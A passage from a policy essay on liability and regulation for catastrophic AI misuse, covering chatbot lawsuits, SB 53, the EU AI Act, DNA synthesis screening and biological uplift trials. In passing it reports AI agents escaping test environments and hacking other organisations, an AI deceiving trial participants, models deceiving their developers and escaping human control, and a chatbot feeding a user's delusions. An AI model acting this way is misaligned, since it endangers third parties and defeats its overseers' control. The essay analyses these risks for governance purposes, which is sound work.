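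Arnold also points out that if companies are liable for misuse of stolen weights but not published ones, they have an incentive to publish their weights to avoid liability. Arnold therefore suggests considering strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness, for malicious use of both stolen and open weights. Congress could limit it to the largest developers to protect smaller open-source projects.

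### The chatbot suits so far

The closest tests are lawsuits over suicides and killings that followed conversations with chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech and let Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, proceed with negligence and product liability claims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* takes the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The sign is modest, because the judge accepted the product claim only for flaws in the app's design, not for the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided them and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

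OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits in August 2026, according to Axios, with claims including wrongful death and mental distress. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google. If true, this would be strong evidence of breach. The allegation also shows how lawsuits can bring out information that a company had no duty to publish.

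*First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, is closer to the misuse problem because the user killed someone else. The victim was his mother, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was conspiring against him. A win for her estate would suggest that a developer can sometimes be liable for a user's violence. It would be less relevant to terrorists, who begin with a plan and often hide it from the model.

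### Why liability weakens as the harm grows

Shavell's point about limited assets matters more as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $200 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $2 billion. The company would refuse to spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though society would be $7 billion better off. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be at most $2 billion.

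Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when the harm is larger than a company can pay for, because a careful company can avoid paying anything. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected total cost if it always pays | Developer's cost if the programme counts as reasonable care |
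|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it has the lowest total cost. Under negligence, if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer chooses that instead, because it costs $50 million and the basic programme would cost $60 million. On these figures, negligence gives the developer no financial reason to adopt the comprehensive programme, though Ramakrishnan thinks it would provide a significant incentive. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one, and improving on the basic one can save the developer at most $50 million. The developer would do better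 to accept the 1 percent risk of disaster and go bankrupt if it happened.

Congress might also protect the company from liability. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, a new law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and created a public fund for victims. That was humane and probably sensible, but a developer that expects similar treatment has even less reason to worry about being sued.

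Civil liability, like the threat of prosecution, can discourage testing, as Ramakrishnan warns. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that strict liability removes this problem, because a company that pays whether or not it was careless has every reason to learn about the risk. Strict liability does remove the worry that tests will produce evidence of carelessness, but test results could still help victims prove causation. Ramakrishnan considers the problem serious enough that frontier AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs, whatever courts do with tort law.

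### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Weil (2024) takes the opposite view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a reply to an article Ramakrishnan co-wrote. Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, and therefore argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one.

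In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The company would pay each of the 100 people $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, so that it pays for the whole risk.

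Weil acknowledges that the legal obstacles are serious. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to one. This leaves some room for exceptions. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the potential harm was much larger. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem and must make their estimate earlier, before they can learn anything about the system from a failure.

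A harder problem is that the scheme depends on near misses. If only one dangerous system in ten causes a small harm before any catastrophe, the company expects to pay a tenth of the right amount, unless courts multiply the damages again. The scheme also suits cyberattacks better than biological ones, because a partly successful cyberattack leaves victims with bills and a reason to sue. If police arrest someone before he releases a pathogen, nobody has an injury to sue over.

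Compulsory insurance could work without a near miss. Weil would require coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. Insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards. For a 1 percent annual risk, a $50 billion policy would cost the developer at least $500 million a year, with or without a disaster. As Weil says, this makes insurance partly a rule that applies before harm occurs.

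But $50 billion is only a twentieth of a $1 trillion loss, and insurers may refuse to sell even that much. After September 11, many stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed in 2002 to share the losses. For nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance and caps their liability, leaving the public exposed to anything above the cap. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because the largest risks are the ones developers most need to bear. An economic model by Chen et al. supports part of Weil's approach. In the model, damages above the actual harm can improve welfare for ordinary losses, but regulation can work better for extreme risks.

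### Strict liability and the spreadsheet comparison

Arnold wanted Congress to make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Tech Policy Press published an argument for treating advanced AI the same way. Under strict liability, the family in the pathogen case would not have to prove breach but would still have to prove causation.

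David Sacks, the former AI czar, has compared AI with spreadsheet software. The comparison makes strict liability for misuse look absurd, because a spreadsheet's maker might have to pay if the software adds up wrongly, but not if a fraudster uses it to keep false accounts. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks a developer should pay if its model teaches a beginner to code well enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, which is one of several such examples from Ramakrishnan.

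I think the comparison between AI and spreadsheets is right for most uses of AI but wrong for the few that matter here. A spreadsheet helps a fraudster little, because he can manage nearly as well with paper, but a model that stands in for a trained virologist would help a terrorist a great deal. AI developers can also watch for dangerous requests on their own services, while a spreadsheet's maker cannot monitor its use on somebody's laptop.

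Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities would answer much of Sacks's objection, but courts have generally applied the dynamite rule to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. This is one reason the rule has not covered gun sales. It is also hard to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid unaided clearly does, but the ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and strict liability could lead developers to block the defenders too. Weil would use subsidies to reward such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular answer, because the developer would still lose money by giving the answer but not by refusing.

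### Bills to narrow liability and bills to widen it

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, according to PPC Land. In April, a WIRED article, partly reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), reported that OpenAI supported it. Munis (2026) reported that Anthropic backed a rival bill.

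SB 3444's shield would remove negligence, the one form of liability that clearly applies now. A developer could still be sued for carelessness that helped someone kill 99 people, but not 100. The thresholds are also low. A company worth $200 billion can easily pay $1 billion, so the bill would remove liability in many cases where it still works well. In return, the public would get safety reports, which have some value, and developers would get predictability. In 2005, Congress gave gunmakers broad protection against suits over criminal misuse of their products. A federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis is much narrower than SB 3444, since it would protect developers only when licensed professionals use their products, PYMNTS reported.

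Other proposals in Congress would make lawsuits easier. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters for catastrophic misuse because most of its victims would never have used the model. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The AI LEAD Act would create federal claims for defective design and failure to warn (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). A narrower 2025 California statute already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

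The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software is a product, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A third party's act does not reduce a company's liability if a defect contributed to the damage. That would help the family in the pathogen case, provided a court accepted that weak safeguards were a defect. But only individuals can claim, so businesses that lose money in a cyberattack cannot use the directive, and it exempts open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. In Britain, it remains unclear whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products, covers software on its own.

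### Civil enforcement by the FTC

Government agencies can use civil law without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A developer that advertised safeguards it did not have would be deceiving its customers. Some experts interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) would also treat break-ins by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive practice.

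In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). States may follow, since more than a dozen attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in.

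These investigations can give the government information that no private plaintiff has yet obtained, but the FTC has less power to punish than to investigate. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. Its usual remedy is an order that binds the company for years, with fines for violations. Such an order could require testing or better safeguards before anyone is hurt, but only from the company the FTC pursued. If the case rests on broken promises, other developers can avoid similar cases by promising less.

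## Rules that apply before any harm: biological materials, exports and frontier AI laws

Unlike an FTC order, a statute can bind everyone who engages in an activity, such as keeping anthrax bacteria or training a very large AI model, before anyone is harmed. The United States has had rules like this for dangerous pathogens since the 1990s. The European Union's rules for frontier AI took effect in 2025, and California's in 2026.

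### Controls on pathogens

In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying to the supplier about his laboratory. Congress regulated shipments of dangerous pathogens the next year, and extended the rules to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001.

These select agent rules now cover about 60 pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. A laboratory must register before holding any of them and must admit federal inspectors. The FBI checks the background of everyone with access. Britain has a similar system under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, which requires laboratories to notify the Home Office before keeping listed pathogens.

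The American rules cover only the pathogens that officials have put on a list, which omits the viruses that cause COVID-19, measles and seasonal flu. The rules also depend on the honesty of people who pass the background check. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist who handled anthrax in his job sent the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Finally, the rules cover genetic material only if it can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or a working toxin, so they leave out shorter pieces of DNA.

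The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, avoids the problem of lists by defining its ban by purpose. It forbids nearly 190 countries to develop, produce or stockpile any biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, so it covers even viruses that don't exist yet. But it binds only governments, and each has to pass its own criminal law for individuals, as Congress did with section 175. The convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for most of the two decades after joining.

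None of these rules restricts advice. If a chatbot explains how to grow anthrax, its developer does not need to register as a laboratory, because giving instructions does not involve handling anthrax.

### Export controls and the problem of testing

Export controls cover some information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's rules cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished information about how to produce the Nipah virus, the 1918 flu virus or ricin. The State Department's rules cover military technology, including pathogens modified for use as weapons. Both exempt information that is already public, such as the contents of a published textbook. A model could still produce controlled information by combining public facts in a way nobody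 has published.

Whether a disclosure counts as an export depends on the recipient's nationality. If an American gives controlled information to a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, but giving the same information to an American colleague there is not an export. The rules make sense for keeping weapons technology from foreign governments, but they do little to stop an American who wants to attack other Americans.

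Export controls can also hinder testing models for dangerous abilities. To find out whether its model could help with a biological weapon, a developer needs experts to question it, and many of the best are not American. The experts' questions, the model's answers and the final report may all contain controlled information. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, getting a licence to share it can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. The Commerce Department's rules allow many biological disclosures to citizens of 43 allied and partner countries without a licence, but the State Department's rules have no such exemption, even for citizens of Britain and Canada.

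A developer can therefore delay its product, test with Americans only, test less, or risk prosecution. Even American testers may be at legal risk, because the Commerce Department forbids them to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this ban does not cover honest safety testing, but the department had not confirmed that when they wrote. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation. The complaint is believable, but neither it nor the article identifies a test that a company abandoned because of these rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

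Bloomfield and colleagues propose a modest remedy: the two departments would confirm that good-faith testing is lawful and exempt approved organisations from case-by-case licensing, subject to record-keeping and audits. They would keep the controls, which also give developers a reason to test, because a developer may have made an illegal export if its public model gives controlled information to a foreign user. The Commerce Department has already used export controls against a developer, making Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, as Lawfare reported.

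### How DNA screening works

A person who cannot get a listed virus from a laboratory might try to build it from synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Scientists built poliovirus from scratch in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's first precautions to that experiment, and by the mid-2000s DNA companies had screening software, though its use was voluntary.

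An order for synthetic DNA is a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, a building block of DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains how companies checked these strings under the US government's 2024 framework. Software compared every stretch of 200 nucleotides, and the protein it would encode, with known organisms. It flagged the order if the closest match was a pathogen on the select agent list, unless a harmless organism had an identical stretch. Companies also checked international orders against the Commerce Department's export list.

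Staff then look into the customer. A virologist at a well-known university will usually get the DNA after answering a few questions. The company should refuse and report a request from someone who gives a home address and no explanation.

Screening is valuable because it happens after an attacker has had to show part of his plan to a company but before he has a pathogen. Unlike most other rules, it also works regardless of which AI model helped him, even an open-weight one.

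But screening can fail in several ways. Checking shorter stretches of DNA catches smaller pieces of a dangerous sequence but raises more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short sequences with dangerous ones. An AI design tool might produce a sequence that works like a known toxin without resembling it. Researchers have demonstrated this weakness and partly fixed it. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA on site, so they do not need to order it from a company.

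### Who has to screen

The 2024 framework came from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. Scientists with federal money for life-science research could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, a federal health agency. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In May he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether a replacement existed.

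The new U.S. DNA screening policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms. Federally funded scientists may buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA synthesis machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and the right to new federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

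The policy is stricter than the one it replaced, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test suppliers' screening instead of letting them vouch for it themselves. But it takes full effect only in October 2027, and its reach depends entirely on federal funding. If someone with no grant orders DNA from a company that serves only private customers, federal law does not require anyone to check the order. That buyer resembles the attacker lawmakers fear much more than a university scientist does. Many suppliers screen all their customers anyway, but the buyer can look for one that does not.

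*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes three biosecurity researchers on other weaknesses in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could split an order into short pieces and buy them from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and that a pathogen can be modified without synthesising DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part in time. Even so, Endy and Esvelt regard the policy as progress.

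California has gone further. Its new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), applies to every company that makes synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state or sells them to customers there, whoever those customers are. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it should take effect in January 2027. Companies must follow the 2024 federal framework, treating every "should" in it as a requirement, and state on their websites that they do so. The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, or about $1.8 million for a full year.

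The law does not provide for audits, so the attorney general will have to detect dishonest companies some other way. It also uses the September 2024 version of the framework, which the federal government has since replaced. Companies will therefore have to comply with both versions, and California's will not require them to screen pieces as short as 50 nucleotides until October 2027.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
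|---|---|---|---|
| Federal screening policy | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without new federal money | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| California's AB 1864 | All makers and sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines in the state | $5,000 a day | Signed |
| S. 3741 | Anyone selling either to people in the United States | $750,000 for a company, $500,000 for an individual | In a Senate committee |

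A national law would close most of the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for all sellers, including resellers, and would enforce them with audits and surprise test orders. It would also let companies compare suspicious orders confidentially, which would address Esvelt's worry about split purchases. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security both support the bill.

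Two other bills are before the House. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a bipartisan bill on DNA synthesis security went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) is narrower and would support technical standards for screening. House leaders listed it for a vote in July. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

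Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, Quartz (2026) reported. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Anthropic backed California's bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) recorded no opposition. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, along with three California bills on other AI issues, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a post by its head of global affairs. AI companies have an obvious interest in rules that fall on a different industry. But the manufacturers would bear the cost themselves, and those that already screen are losing business to competitors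 that do not.

The cost of screening appears to be small. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how often someone would attempt an attack, so it is rough at best, but the estimate would have to be far too high for screening to cost more than it is worth.

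Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory across the EU if the European Parliament and national governments agree to it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. That would work better under S. 3741 than under the current policy, which foreign companies can ignore if they do not sell to federally funded laboratories.

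### Which AI developers the new laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The three laws share their scope, definitions and core duties, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them.

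SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Wang and colleagues distrust measures like computing power, and a strong model can fall below both thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. California's revenue test could also exempt a well-funded start-up with a powerful model but no customers from most of the state's duties. The European Commission can still designate a model below the EU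 threshold as risky if its abilities justify it.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers misuse, such as expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, as well as models that escape human control, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as the law's target. It excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, so it is close to the idea of uplift.

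The definition is much narrower for cyberattacks, which count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a chain of hospitals, the attack falls outside the definition, however many patients die. This is a serious gap for catastrophic misuse. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no such limit. It broadly includes serious harm to public health or security and sets no minimum number of deaths.

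### What developers have to publish and report

A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what results would lead it to add safeguards, and how it protects its model's weights from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. If it changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic dangers and protects employees who warn the authorities about them.

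California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours and is setting up an office to oversee developers. Before SB 53 became law, its sponsor's office gave "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example of what companies would report.

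The law as passed requires developers to report most kinds of incident only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. A developer that catches a user trying to build a biological weapon and closes the account does not have to tell the state. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the developer must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The state will therefore miss many of the early warnings that would help it decide whether stronger rules are necessary.

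OpenAI has pointed to a related gap. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company asked California to add rules to SB 53. One proposal, as Lehane describes it, would require a developer whose model breaks into another organisation's systems during testing to notify that organisation promptly. This would help companies like Hugging Face, but it would not reveal attempted misuse by customers.

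The AI Act's reporting duty has a similar weakness. It covers "serious incidents", which the Act defines by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that reveals a dangerous AI ability but does little damage may not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software library service RubyGems, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian health portal in June. The institute suspects that uncertainty about the definition is partly responsible and wants regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

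### Breaking a promise and missing a standard

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety for models. Suppose one company promises filters that stop 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, but they stop 95 percent. That company has broken the law. A rival that promised only "appropriate" filters probably has not, even if its filters stop only 60 percent.

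As with FTC cases, a developer therefore has a reason to promise less. The law limits this somewhat by listing the subjects a framework must cover, and journalists and rivals can compare the published versions. A vague framework could also hurt the developer in a negligence suit. But a developer that finds its own rule too expensive can change it if it explains why.

The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that saves $10 million by quietly dropping a safeguard is still better off after paying the maximum for a single violation. For the largest companies, bad publicity and the effect on future lawsuits probably matter more than the fine.

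The best defence of SB 53 is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write a good common standard. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) explains that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose what they do, which is meant to produce the evidence for later laws.

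This is a sensible way to begin, since a test written into law in 2025 might be useless by now. But California relies more on trust than on verification, because companies choose and run the tests while the state receives documents. Ziosi accepts that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents, and that basic choices remain open, such as how detailed a framework has to be. If officials accept general statements, the law will yield little evidence beyond what companies were already publishing voluntarily.

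Illinois requires leading developers to hire independent auditors every year (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run. But the auditor measures the company against the company's own standards, so the rival with weak filters in the example above would pass. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, along with a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but both were dropped in negotiations over the final law. The ban would have set a common standard, though a vague one that courts would have had to define.

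A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any state law. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which considers it the best proposal in Congress, independent experts would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices were adequate and whether the companies followed them. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's value would depend on how the experts defined "adequate" and whether they could find a company's practices inadequate while that company was paying them.

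### The European Union's powers and the research exemption

The AI Act comes closer to a common standard than any American state law. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft, regardless of their own policies. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, describes one way to comply. It requires signatories to assess risks that include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Each company still sets its own limits, but the European Commission can decide that those limits are too weak.

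Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which could be much more than it saved by dropping an expensive safeguard.

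The first test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

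Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these events. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents were still in testing. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents attacked real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which fits poorly here because the agents were supposed to stay inside it.

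The dispute also matters for deliberate misuse. A developer usually discovers what a model can do before releasing it, and a spy or disloyal employee could steal the model then. If the exemption is as broad as those lawyers claim, the Act's duty to protect a model from theft might not begin until the developer puts it on sale.

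## What experiments show about biological uplift

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require large developers to assess whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, in which researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Each trial measures only part of the work an attack would require, such as writing a plan, answering questions about virology or growing cells in a laboratory, and the results depend heavily on which part is tested.

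### The early trials of written plans

In January 2024 RAND, an American think tank, published a trial in which small teams planned a fictional biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use one of two unnamed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better. The trial found "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans", meaning that chance could explain differences of this size. Hyperdimensional cited this result as a reason to doubt the danger. The models also refused some requests, so the trial tested their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

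OpenAI published its own trial of GPT-4 the same month, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet alone or with GPT-4, and gave the biologists a research version of the model that refused fewer requests. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

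By 2025 the results had changed enough to affect a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had treated an average score of 80 percent as the level at which a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that in a trial of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one Anthropic employee scored 91 percent, but the averages stayed below 80 percent.

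Plans written with the next model, Claude Opus 4, scored about two and a half times as high as the control group's. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards, as a precaution and not because it had found the model dangerous. With eight to ten people in a group, one or two talented participants can change the average a lot. A plan can also earn most of the marks and still fail if it gets an essential step wrong.

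### Models that know more than virologists

A second kind of evidence comes from exams such as the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, which measures how well people and AI models can work out why laboratory experiments have gone wrong and how to fix them. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Their score was low partly because the marking is strict and requires a candidate to pick out every correct statement in a list. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, outperformed 94 percent of the experts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57 percent.

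A related exam covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes both exams, cautions that the virology test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

A model's exam score doesn't show how much of its knowledge a novice can use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked for up to 13 hours on computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests. Some could use only the internet, while the rest could also consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

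With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the exam about potential weapons, for example, they averaged 41 percent and the experts 31 percent. The study's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is a ratio of odds, but accuracy with AI was only about three and a half times accuracy without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

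On most tests, the models alone beat the novices using them. The novices evidently didn't know when to trust the answers. About 90 percent of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is worrying, though the participants were solving exam problems rather than openly asking for a weapon.

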